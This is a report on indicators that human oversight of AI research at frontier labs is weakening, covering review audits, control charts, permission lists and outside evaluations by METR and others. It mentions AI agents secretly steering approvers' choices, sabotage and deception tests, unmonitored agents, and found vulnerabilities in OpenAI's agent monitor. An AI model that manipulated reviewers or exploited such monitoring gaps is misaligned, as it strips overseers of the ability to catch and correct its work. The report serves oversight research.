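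The commission knew which variable to examine because it knew how the shuttle had failed, so this is less damning than it seems. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a historical episode had ended judged that ending more predictable than did people who didn't know. Vaughan makes the related point that the warnings that look obvious in retrospect reached NASA's engineers as mixed, weak or routine signals.

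The Challenger history is also subject to selection bias. Organisations relax rules all the time, often because experience shows that a rule was too strict, and the cases that turn out well are rarely written about. The history shows how drift can lead to disaster, but we can't use it to estimate how often that happens.

The objection is strong against picking ominous decisions out of a lab's past, but weaker against a count whose rules the lab fixed beforehand. A lab can write down which changes need a human reader and how many exceptions per quarter would trigger an inquiry, then count exceptions in every team, including those that never have an incident. It should compare each quarter's count with the original limit as well as with the previous quarter's, since NASA's comparisons with earlier damage helped make the damage seem normal.

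### Exceptions, overdue fixes and permissions

Waivers and emergency merges are the closest equivalent to NASA's waived constraint. An engineer repairing a crashed training run at night may have good reason to merge a fix before anyone reviews it, so a lab should record why each exception happened and whether someone reviewed the change afterwards. Six exceptions from one team that is always short of reviewers are more worrying than a dozen for unrelated emergencies.

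A count of waivers can be most misleading once drift is complete, because a lab that has dropped a review requirement no longer needs to waive it. In the invented example below, a lab makes 1,000 high-risk changes a quarter. In the third quarter, it stops requiring a human to read short changes, and reviewers stop reading them.

| Quarter | High-risk changes that need a human reader | Waivers | High-risk changes that nobody read |
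|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 1,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Third | 600 | 10 | 410 |

Waivers fall from 80 to 10 while unread changes increase fivefold. The new rule could be sensible if automated review handles short changes well, but a lab would have to test that. It should also keep counting under the old rule for a while after any rule change.

Overdue safety actions show whether a lab repairs the weaknesses it already knows about. At Texas City, the completion rate for safety actions fell in the years before the explosion. A lab's overdue actions might include fixing a misconfigured sandbox or extending a monitor to cover a new kind of agent.

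The figure for overdue actions improves if managers extend deadlines or stop opening new actions. If 10 of 40 actions are late and managers postpone the deadlines for eight of them, only two remain overdue, but nobody has fixed anything. Counting lateness from the original deadline prevents this, and reporting the most serious actions separately keeps a few dangerous delays from being hidden among many trivial repairs.

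Chan and colleagues propose that companies keep a permission list, which records the actions AI systems may take and how much human approval, if any, each one requires. They consider it one of the easiest oversight measures to start with. The list is useful as an early signal mainly because somebody must add a permission before an agent uses it, so the list can change before any agent makes an error with the new permission.

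The length of the list of actions an agent may take without approval means little, because permission to edit a scratch file and permission to start a training run each add one entry. A lab should count only actions that could do serious harm. It should also compare the list with its logs, since an engineer who automatically approves every request gives the agent more freedom than the list shows.

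Longer lists of permissions aren't always worse. Anthropic has argued that requiring manual approval for every agent action creates friction without necessarily improving safety, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. That is plausible, given how routinely its users approve requests. A lab that regularly grants permissions and almost never withdraws them would be more worrying. OpenAI did reduce permissions in July 2026, when it restored a training service under much tighter restrictions.

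### Reviewers, hours and compute

Staffing can change well before anyone finds a defect that got past review. At the software firm that doubled its output per developer, reviewers per change fell by half, but engineers did not revert a larger share of changes. The drop in reviewers per change was an early sign of pressure on reviewers, but quality may not have declined.

A headcount can also hide a loss of expertise. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the seniority of researchers as well as their number. Even that measure can overstate how many people are available, since some people with authority to approve changes may hardly ever review one. A lab could instead count the people who reviewed at least, say, ten high-risk changes in the past month. It should also track the share of approvals that came from the busiest few reviewers, because if they give most of the approvals, losing one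 of them can remove much of the expertise.

Time spent on oversight is closer to what matters. Chan and colleagues propose measuring it with software that automatically sorts researchers' working time into activities. OpenAI reported in November 2026 on how its researchers spend their time, so a lab can evidently collect this kind of information.

Review hours can rise for bad reasons or fall for good ones. Some Anthropic staff spent longer on tasks when they used Claude because they had to clean up or understand its code. Better tools might let the same people check more in less time. Software can also count time when a review page is open but the reviewer is thinking about something else. If staff suspect managers will use the data to judge them, they may leave the page open on purpose, so a lab should collect the data by team.

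The share of a lab's resources that goes to safety is a broader signal. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). IT之家 adds that the estimate is conservative. It excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the separate computing that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content. Safety research also usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the share understates the effort spent on it.

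Anthropic chose to track computing partly because it is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Outsiders may be able to verify how much computing a lab used, but would find it harder to verify what it was used for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary between capabilities work and other work is fuzzy. They look for a definition that would still hold if companies relabelled their activities to avoid it, and they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss real capabilities work.

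A single week can also be unrepresentative. Suppose a lab uses 6 units of computing for safety and 94 for everything else. If it pauses half of the other work, safety's share rises from 6% to 11%, although nobody has done any more safety research.

Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little computing as negligible, which makes sense for slowing AI progress. But reviewing a change or investigating an odd result takes a person's time and almost no computing. Safety's share of computing is a poor indicator of how much people check AI work, because a lab could double that share while cutting its review team. Safety's share of staff is a better indicator, but it can also mislead if most of the safety staff study future models instead of checking current work.

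### Are staff losing the ability to check?

The best evidence that AI help can weaken understanding comes from randomised experiments in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). 52 mostly junior software developers worked on tasks with a Python library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and the rest without. In a quiz soon afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill that reviewers need. The group with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

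How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain ideas did much better in the quiz than those who had it write the code, but people chose their own approach, so that comparison isn't experimental. The experiments tested whether people learn something new within about an hour. They suggest that an experienced engineer may learn less about the systems that agents build for her from now on, but they don't show that she forgets a system she already knows.

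In Anthropic's 2025 study of its own staff, more than half of the 132 survey respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to Claude, which suggests that most were still checking its work closely that summer. Some staff said in interviews that they were losing skills, or no longer learned how a system worked by debugging it themselves. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", because people need coding skills to supervise Claude and may lose those skills by relying on it.

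Other interviewees disagreed. One said the skills could come back if they were needed, and others compared the change to the move from low-level programming to languages that manage memory automatically. Most programmers lost a deep understanding of memory without disaster. The comparison depends on reliability. The software that translates those languages rarely makes mistakes, so few programmers need to check it, but agents still make enough mistakes that labs require people to review their work.

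The study can't show how common skill loss is. Anthropic did not test anyone's skills, and the responses were not anonymous. It recruited about half the respondents through open posts on Slack and the rest by contacting 207 people, of whom 31% answered. It then interviewed the first 53 who responded. People with strong opinions about Claude may therefore be overrepresented.

Labs can also give staff surveys too much weight. METR (2026) reviewed a survey cited in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

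The more recent evidence is anecdotal. An Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they had not written any code for about five months. Chan and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. Both statements are about writing code, and a person who has stopped writing it may read more of it than before. One interviewee in 2025 estimated that at least 70% of their work had become reviewing and revising. The OpenAI team whose members may merge changes without reading them is a clearer example of people giving up reading, but it is one team that chose to work that way.

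Rather than rely on anecdotes, a lab could track the share of high-risk changes approved by someone who had recently worked on the affected system. In Anthropic's interviews, staff said they now take on work outside their expertise, which suggests that this share may be falling. One engineer recalled Claude proposing something "really smart in the dangerous way", which only an experienced person would have recognised as a problem.

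The count would be misleading if "worked on" included directing an agent without studying what it did. A lab could check for this by occasionally asking engineers to diagnose an old failure without AI help and comparing each person's results with their earlier ones. Some Anthropic staff already practise without Claude to maintain their skills.

### When colleagues stop asking each other for help

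Attendance at OpenAI's help sessions is falling, probably because agents answer questions faster, and the team that ended its sessions did so to spend the time on other improvements to its systems. But when researchers bring failing experiments to colleagues, those colleagues also see the experiments. A colleague might fix the error and then ask an unplanned question, such as why the test data overlap with the training data.

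Anthropic's staff describe the same trade-off. One interviewee sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude, though about half of the interviewees said collaboration in their teams had not changed. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked them questions less often, but thought the junior colleagues got better answers and learned faster. Another Anthropic employee said in 2026 that small favours between colleagues used to create "a little mutual awareness", which asking Claude does not create.

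A lab can't separate the gain from the loss by tracking attendance. It could instead sample experiments that influenced a decision and count how many someone outside the project had examined before the decision. If that share holds steady as attendance falls, the lab has probably lost little oversight. If the share falls too, the lab could schedule a short discussion of each important experiment, which would restore the second look without making anyone wait for technical help.

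### When a lab rewrites its promises

Written commitments can change before any daily practice does. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, first published in 2023, required it to have adequate safeguards before it developed more dangerous models. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, summarised the promise in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*: if the company believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, it "would stop building them".

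In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* he feared that without fixed thresholds, risk could build up gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

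Painter's objection is essentially about drift. When people judge each case afresh, their judgements can gradually become more permissive, whereas a fixed threshold forces someone to decide openly whether to cross it. But NASA's experience shows that a threshold isn't enough by itself, because the officials responsible for the launch constraint could also waive it.

Anthropic's later actions fit its stated reason reasonably well. In September 2026 Amodei called on the leading developers to slow down together, and the company published its measures of AI development to support such a plan. The February policy also introduced regular risk reports, including the August one that disclosed the unmonitored agents. The revision therefore weakened a promise to stop but gave outsiders more information about the company's failures, which a tally of weakened commitments would miss.

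The timing of a revision can be more informative than the number of revisions. A lab may relax a limit because it has learned something, but it has a stronger motive to find reasons for doing so when the limit is about to apply than when it is years away. Anthropic made its change in the month when it was training Claude Mythos Preview, which it later judged riskier than its earlier models. That timing is worth questioning, though it doesn't establish that the old policy would have stopped the training.

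Unchanged wording isn't reassuring either, because a lab can keep a promise on paper that nobody intends to honour. Its behaviour when stopping is expensive is better evidence. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and Anthropic froze its training environments for a month, which delayed their work, but both acted after finding serious problems. A stricter test would be whether a lab delays valuable work before anything has gone wrong, because it cannot yet show that its checks are adequate.

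## How could the signals be combined into a working set?

A lab can't watch every signal that might show human oversight is weakening, because each one takes time to collect. It has to choose a few measures, learn how much they vary by chance, and decide what it will do when one falls.

### What Chan and colleagues would track

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, and nine of them are relevant to oversight. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how feasible each metric is.

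| Metric | What a lab would record | What it helps to estimate | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of sabotage attempts that the lab's checks detect when an AI is told to subvert research | Oversight capacity | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment evaluations | How readily models deceive, sabotage or cheat in tests | Oversight demand | High |
| Staff views | Researchers' estimates of how much AI helps them, including with oversight | Oversight capacity | High |
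| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run, and how people checked it | Demand and oversight achieved | Low to moderate |
| Time allocation | Hours that researchers spend on each activity, including review | Oversight achieved | Moderate |
| Retrospectives | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Demand and oversight achieved | Low to moderate |
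| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Oversight demand | Low to moderate |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Capacity and oversight achieved | Moderate to high |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take, and the approval each one needs | Oversight demand | Moderate to high |

They consider high-stakes decisions, time allocation and permission lists the easiest places for a company to start tracking oversight. Subversion incidents take somewhat more effort, and retrospectives take the most.

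This advice seems inconsistent with their low-to-moderate rating for the survey of high-stakes decisions. The survey is simple, but a company must first settle which decisions are high-stakes. It could begin with large training runs, which already need approval, and add a few questions to the approval procedure. The approver might record whether AI drew up the options, whether people adopted its recommendation largely unchanged, and whether it raised a risk that changed the decision.

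Chan and colleagues single out as worrying the case where AI plays a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work increase. Either change could be harmless alone. AI may contribute to more decisions because it has become more reliable, and defects may increase because staff hand it more throwaway scripts. If both happen, the lab may be relying more heavily on systems whose work is getting worse. By the same reasoning, a longer permission list is more worrying when people spend fewer hours on review.

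The list is better suited to describing how oversight changes than to raising an alarm. Chan and colleagues concede that many of the metrics are lagging indicators, and they set no thresholds. In a post introducing the work, they say that how to respond is a question for future research. Most of the nine metrics concern how much oversight a lab needs or could provide. Only red-teaming and retrospectives directly test whether the lab's checks catch anything.

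### Six measures for three barriers

The set below is an untested illustration, made up for this report, for one imaginary lab. It covers the review of high-risk code, the supervision of running agents and the sign-off of large training runs. A lab needs checks at several points because people see different things at each. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch low-level errors in how it is carried out. It also recommends judging oversight by what people detect, how well and how fast they intervene, and whether the system recovers, rather than by whether an approval button exists.

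Each barrier therefore gets two measures, as in HSE's dual assurance. One tracks whether people do the check, and the other tracks whether the check works.

| Barrier | Measure | Denominator | Warning direction | Innocent explanation | Likely way of gaming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review: done | Changes that their reviewer can explain | 200 changes a month, drawn at random from all merged high-risk changes, read or unread | Down | Stand-ins covered for absent reviewers | Teams label risky changes low-risk |
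| Code review: works | Planted faults that reviewers catch | All faults planted in high-risk changes that quarter | Down | The new faults are harder to spot | Someone leaks which changes contain them |
| Agent supervision: done | Serious alerts that a person examines within an hour | All serious alerts that month, including unopened ones | Down | A new monitor set off a burst of false alarms | Staff open alerts and close them unread |
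| Agent supervision: works | Staged misbehaviour that someone stops within an hour | All staged cases, including those the monitor misses | Down | An outage delayed the alerts | Organisers stage obvious cases in office hours |
| Training sign-off: done | Runs whose approver wrote down a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation | All runs above a fixed amount of computing | Down | Staff restarted unchanged runs after hardware faults | Teams split a run into parts below the limit |
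| Training sign-off: works | Flawed proposals that approvers send back | All flawed proposals planted that year | Down | The flaws are subtler than last year's | Approvers send back nearly everything |

For code, an examiner from outside the team reads each sampled change, then asks its reviewer what it does, what it could break and why the agent wrote it that way. A change that nobody read counts as a failure. Each check is much shorter than a comprehension audit, but if the examiner needs 30 minutes to read a change and 10 to question its reviewer, 200 checks a month take her 133 hours, close to a full-time job. The reviewers spend another 33 hours between them. The planted faults are still necessary because a reviewer can understand a change and overlook what is wrong with it.

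For running agents, speed matters as much as detection. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) divides the delay into the time from the agent's action to the alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A lab that measured only how quickly the review began would have rated its response excellent. A staged case avoids this problem because it counts as a success only when someone stops the agent.

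Unopened alerts belong in the denominator because otherwise a backlog would not show up. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 alerts at a company whose staff review about 50 transcripts a week. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly two years. They acknowledge that staff could work faster in an emergency, but nobody outside the labs knows how much faster. They also found no published test of the people who review the alerts, although labs have begun to stress-test the monitors that raise them.

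For training runs, the danger is that approvers just accept what the agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it unaided, so the figure overstates the agent's influence, but it is high enough to justify asking approvers for their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest planting flawed proposals and counting how many people override them. As with planted faults in code, the lab should also count how often people wrongly refuse sound proposals.

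Large runs are rare, so the sign-off measures produce too few cases to give reliable rates. Suppose approvers normally send back 80% of flawed proposals and the lab plants five of them a year. Approvers would miss at least two of the five in about 26% of years even if oversight hadn't declined. The lab should therefore investigate each miss individually, starting with what the approver read and how long the decision took.

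### When is a low reading more than chance?

The code measure has enough cases for a control chart, which plots a measure over time against limits that chance alone would seldom cross. Suppose that 92% of the 200 sampled changes normally pass the explanation check. If changes pass or fail independently, the standard deviation of the monthly pass rate is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 200) = 0.0192, or about 1.9 percentage points.

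The lower limit is conventionally three standard deviations below the average, at 92 − 3 × 1.92, or about 86.2%. The reading is below the limit if 172 or fewer of the 200 changes pass.

| True pass rate | Chance that a given month falls below the limit |
|---|---|
| 92% (no decline) | 0.3% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 88% | 22% |
| 84% | 81% |
| 80% | 99% |

If review has not declined, the pass rate would fall below the limit by chance about once in 30 years. A single month below the limit therefore deserves an inquiry, but the test may have changed rather than the review. A new examiner may ask harder questions, or one reviewer covering for colleagues may have approved 30 of the sampled changes, which would then tend to pass or fail together. Such clusters make the pass rate vary more than the formula assumes, so the lab should widen the limits if ordinary months vary more than expected. A month at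 88% needs no response by itself, since chance produces one that low about every three years.

If the pass rate declines slowly, by half a percentage point a month, it takes a year to fall below the 86.2% limit. By then, the share of changes that reviewers can't explain has risen from 8% to 14%. The decline shows up sooner if the last three months of checks are pooled. The pass rate across 600 checks varies less, so its lower limit is higher, at 88.7%, and the same decline crosses it in the eighth month.

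This works only if the lab keeps its original baseline. If it recalculated the monthly limit after the average had fallen to 90%, the limit would drop to 83.6%, and the lab would come to treat the decline as normal, much as NASA did with O-ring damage.

The baseline may also be too low. A control chart can show that review is stable, but not that it is good. If the lab merges 1,000 high-risk changes a month and reviewers can consistently explain 92% of them, that still leaves about 80 they can't explain. If the chart was started after review had already weakened, it could stay within its limits indefinitely. The lab therefore needs a separate target based on the harm at stake, perhaps 98% for code that scores the next model. If it misses that target every month, it needs to change how people review, for example by making agents submit smaller changes, rather than look for what went wrong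 in one particular month.

Two mild dips in the same month can matter more than one. Suppose a dip in the alert measure is as unlikely as the explanation check's dip to 88%, and the two measures vary independently. Both dips would then occur in the same month about once in 90 years. If both occur just before a product launch, the lab should suspect a shared cause, such as reviewers working to the same deadline.

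### Thresholds that move with the work

A threshold that was safe last year may be too lenient now. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends two linked sets of thresholds, one for the level of risk and one for the controls, so that the controls keep risk within tolerance as AI becomes more capable. Suppose 20 of a lab's 1,000 high-risk changes a month contain a serious fault, and reviewers catch 80% of those 20 and miss four. If the number of changes doubles and the share with faults stays the same, reviewers must catch 90% of the faulty changes to still miss only four. An indicator with a fixed threshold of 80% would stay green even if they missed eight.

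Measures of exposure are useful for setting thresholds but are poor indicators of decay. When agents take over more high-risk work, the lab should require a higher catch rate before expanding their role further.

Thresholds can also govern when a lab may relax a check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends using data on agents' demonstrated performance to decide when to require less human approval. This is better than fixing an agent's autonomy permanently. But an agent can look reliable because nobody catches its faults, so a lab should relax an approval only after a recent test has shown a high catch rate, and restore it if the rate falls.

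*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that the correct threshold is not yet established, especially for people who supervise many agents at once.

### Should a lab fix its response in advance?

For code review, the imaginary lab might commit to increasingly disruptive responses. After one month below 86.2%, a second examiner repeats some of the checks and the head of the team explains the result within a week. If the three-month average falls below 88.7%, the lab merges high-risk code only as fast as its reviewers can read it closely, and moves reviewers over from other work. If the catch rate on planted faults has fallen as well, say from 80% to 60%, the lab pauses agents' work on that class of code until reviewers' catch rate recovers on a new batch of planted faults. The lab should prepare that batch beforehand, because it needs dozens of faults and creating them during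 the pause would prolong an expensive delay.

The main reason to decide all this early is that people judge badly when stopping is costly, as the NRC's compromise over Davis-Besse suggests. AI agents also keep working while people argue. With a rule agreed beforehand, the person who raises the alarm doesn't have to win a debate with colleagues waiting to launch. HSE says there is little point in collecting the information unless people follow up each deviation from the tolerance.

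The case against hard limits is that nobody has validated the measures. Bodkin and colleagues accept that their proxies for understanding, such as the frequency of review comments, have no clear threshold below which understanding has degraded, and they warn that stable readings are not evidence of good understanding. They quote one of 25 AI researchers surveyed about limits on automated research: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk. The same objection applies to the 86.2% limit, which was calculated from an average and a sample size rather than an estimate of harm. If such a limit blocks an urgent security fix for no good reason, staff will learn to work around it.

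Chance alone would rarely cause false alarms, only about one every five years even with six measures whose limits are as strict as the one for code. The greater danger is a hard limit on a measure that has little to do with whether people catch faults. So the automatic responses should be easy to reverse, such as an inquiry or slower merges, and a pause should require two different kinds of evidence. The pause should then take effect unless a named executive outside the team overrides it in writing. The lab would have to count the overrides, given how often NASA waived its own launch constraint.

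No frontier lab appears to have tied measures of human oversight to a fixed response. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on automation and interventions, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither has proposed values at which those figures would trigger limits. The labs' safety policies do contain thresholds for AI research, but these depend on what AI can do, not on how carefully people review its work. Chan and colleagues describe Anthropic's threshold as compressing two years of earlier AI progress into one, and OpenAI's "High" level as a model that helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would.

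Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more research, but Pistillo and colleagues reported in November 2026 that it had not said which decisions. They also infer from public information that staff should either dismiss an alert as false or pause the agent within 30 minutes. This rule is the closest thing to a fixed response, and it is useful for a single incident, but it doesn't commit a lab to do anything if its staff miss the deadline more often each month.

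### Who owns the numbers, and when should one go?

HSE advises giving one person the job of collecting the data, reporting to management and raising the alarm. At a lab, this person should not manage the reviewers or answer for a launch date. Someone else, who controls the work, has the duty to respond. Bodkin and colleagues divide responsibility similarly when an audit fails. Auditors report the failure, and an executive over the organisation responsible has to make sure it is fixed.

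The readings should not be used to set performance pay. CCPS lists independence from pressure for a particular outcome among the qualities of a good indicator, and Goodhart's law suggests that tying pay to the readings would make them less reliable. Reviewers paid by their pass rate on the explanation check would avoid difficult changes, and their managers would prefer a lenient examiner.

One objection is that people neglect work that nobody rewards, as may have happened at Texas City. A lab can answer this objection by rewarding managers for responding to bad readings on time. Managers would then have less reason to hide bad readings than if their pay depended on good ones.

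HSE's interval of a few years between indicator reviews is too long for a lab. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that findings about agent monitoring can go out of date quickly because labs keep changing how they monitor. A lab could review its set every quarter, and whenever a new model takes over much of the work. It should also examine how staff handled past alerts and whether they acted soon enough to prevent harm, as the same paper suggests. If agents often do damage within ten minutes, meeting a one-hour limit doesn't show that staff responded in time.

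A lab should retire an indicator when the check it relies on no longer exists, or when its readings no longer match better evidence. If reviewers who explain changes well catch no more planted faults than reviewers who explain them badly, the explanation check may not be worth the 133 hours a month it takes. Persistent bad readings are not a reason to retire an indicator. The lab should keep each indicator until it has resolved any open alarm, and run the replacement alongside the old one for several months so that the changeover can't hide a decline.

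## Could anyone outside a lab see these signals and trust them?

The public can see very little of how people check AI work inside frontier labs, and most of what it sees comes from the labs themselves. Outside assessors have begun to see more, on terms the labs largely set. Governments could demand figures on this oversight, but early frontier AI laws have done little to make labs report them.

### What the public can infer

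In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on ways to tell how automated AI research has become. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) lists the indicators proposed by the participants, who came from frontier labs, government, universities and civil society.

Some of these indicators test what AI models can do. Outsiders can run such tests on released models, but the results don't show whether anyone checks the models' work. Seven others are signs from inside the companies. CSET marked the ones it thought especially valuable and the ones it thought especially feasible to collect now. The last column relates each sign to human checks.

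| Sign from inside a company | CSET's marks | What it could show about human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Size and sophistication of the tasks given to AI | Valuable | How often people review the work or intervene |
| Employment patterns | None | Whether the lab is losing people who could review |
| Distribution of research spending | None | How far managers trust experiments that AI designed |
| Researchers' impressions | Valuable, feasible | Where staff think the work still needs a person |
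| Gap between internal and released models | Feasible | How long a model works inside the lab before outsiders can test it |
| Pace of research progress | Valuable, feasible | How quickly the work that people must check is changing |
| Kinds of task that research involves | None | Whether people keep finding new work that AI can't do |

Only the first sign includes human review, and CSET did not mark it as easy to collect. Toner and colleagues propose it as a rough measure of how much AI contributes, so by that measure a lab whose staff had stopped looking at the work would seem more automated rather than worse supervised. To tell the difference, outsiders would also need to know how often reviewers catch errors.

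Published figures support some inferences. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher gets done, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, but anyone worried about thinner review would want evidence for that assumption.

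Released models only partly show how fast a lab is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one jump in capability and otherwise steady progress. That explanation no longer fits once the scores of its internal models are added. It is even harder to tell from a model how closely people read the code behind it.

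Toner and colleagues say voluntary disclosures are patchy because collecting the information takes resources, some of it would help competitors, and a lab may prefer to release figures that attract investors. But Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, found that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report revealed alarming facts the company had no obligation to share. He cautioned that readers still have to presume the company did not silently leave out the worst.

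### What METR could see at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

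Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

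This estimate suggests that the demand for oversight is growing. If faster progress doubles the number of important research decisions each month, and the same people check them in the same hours, each decision gets half as much attention. Because the estimate concerns speed, it isn't evidence that Anthropic's human checks are strong or weak.

Readers can't verify the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that the missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

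METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, the subject of the company's own 6% estimate. This check would have come closer to oversight than the rest of the work, but Anthropic dropped it midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Safety's share of computing is a poor guide to how well people review AI work, but a lab that can drop this check could also drop a check of its code review.

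METR also reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report said about automated research. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

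The difference is small, but Anthropic's threshold for AI research is itself a factor of two, meaning two years of earlier progress made in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already (quoted by Mowshowitz).

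An indicator of human oversight could run into the same problem. Suppose a lab has promised to slow its merges if fewer than 86.2% of sampled changes pass the explanation check. If the reading is 86%, its managers have a motive to decide that two disputed changes should have passed. Someone who can see the individual results is much better placed to object than someone who sees only the lab's verdict.

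Even a good outside review can arrive late. METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it assessed. That may be soon enough to correct a lab's reasoning, but it is too slow to be the main warning that its reviewers have stopped catching faults.

### Have the labs given the access they promised?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". Their role would include verifying safety practices and reporting incidents, according to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026). That role is broad enough to cover checking human review of AI work.

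Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI has started more cautiously. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers consider the pilot far short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,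 welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners but agrees it doesn't meet the pledge.

The published plans of two of the partners focus more on models than on the people who check them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months with limited access. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, including during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Both projects could improve oversight, but neither plan includes testing whether OpenAI's staff would catch a fault in a pull request.

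Bot Mutiny reports that in an earlier exercise, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing part of its oversight and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, though METR has not verified this. Such findings are more useful than a count of alerts because they identify misbehaviour the monitor could miss. Repeating the test would show whether the patches worked.

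Testing human reviewers in the same way would not need a much larger team. Two and a half people working 40 hours a week for eleven weeks put in about 1,100 hours, roughly the auditor time that Bodkin and colleagues budget for a pilot of 22 comprehension audits. Getting a lab to agree to have its reviewers tested is a bigger obstacle than staffing the work.

### What governments can require

Toner and colleagues judged in January 2026 that California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier labs, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models did little to reveal how far AI research had been automated. Their indicators include the frequency of human review, so the judgement applies to that measure too. The assessment is general, and it doesn't cover New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's 2026 act.

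Toner and colleagues warn that the EU's AI Act may not apply to models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. Much of the work that most needs checking happens before a model has customers, so rules that start at release would miss it.

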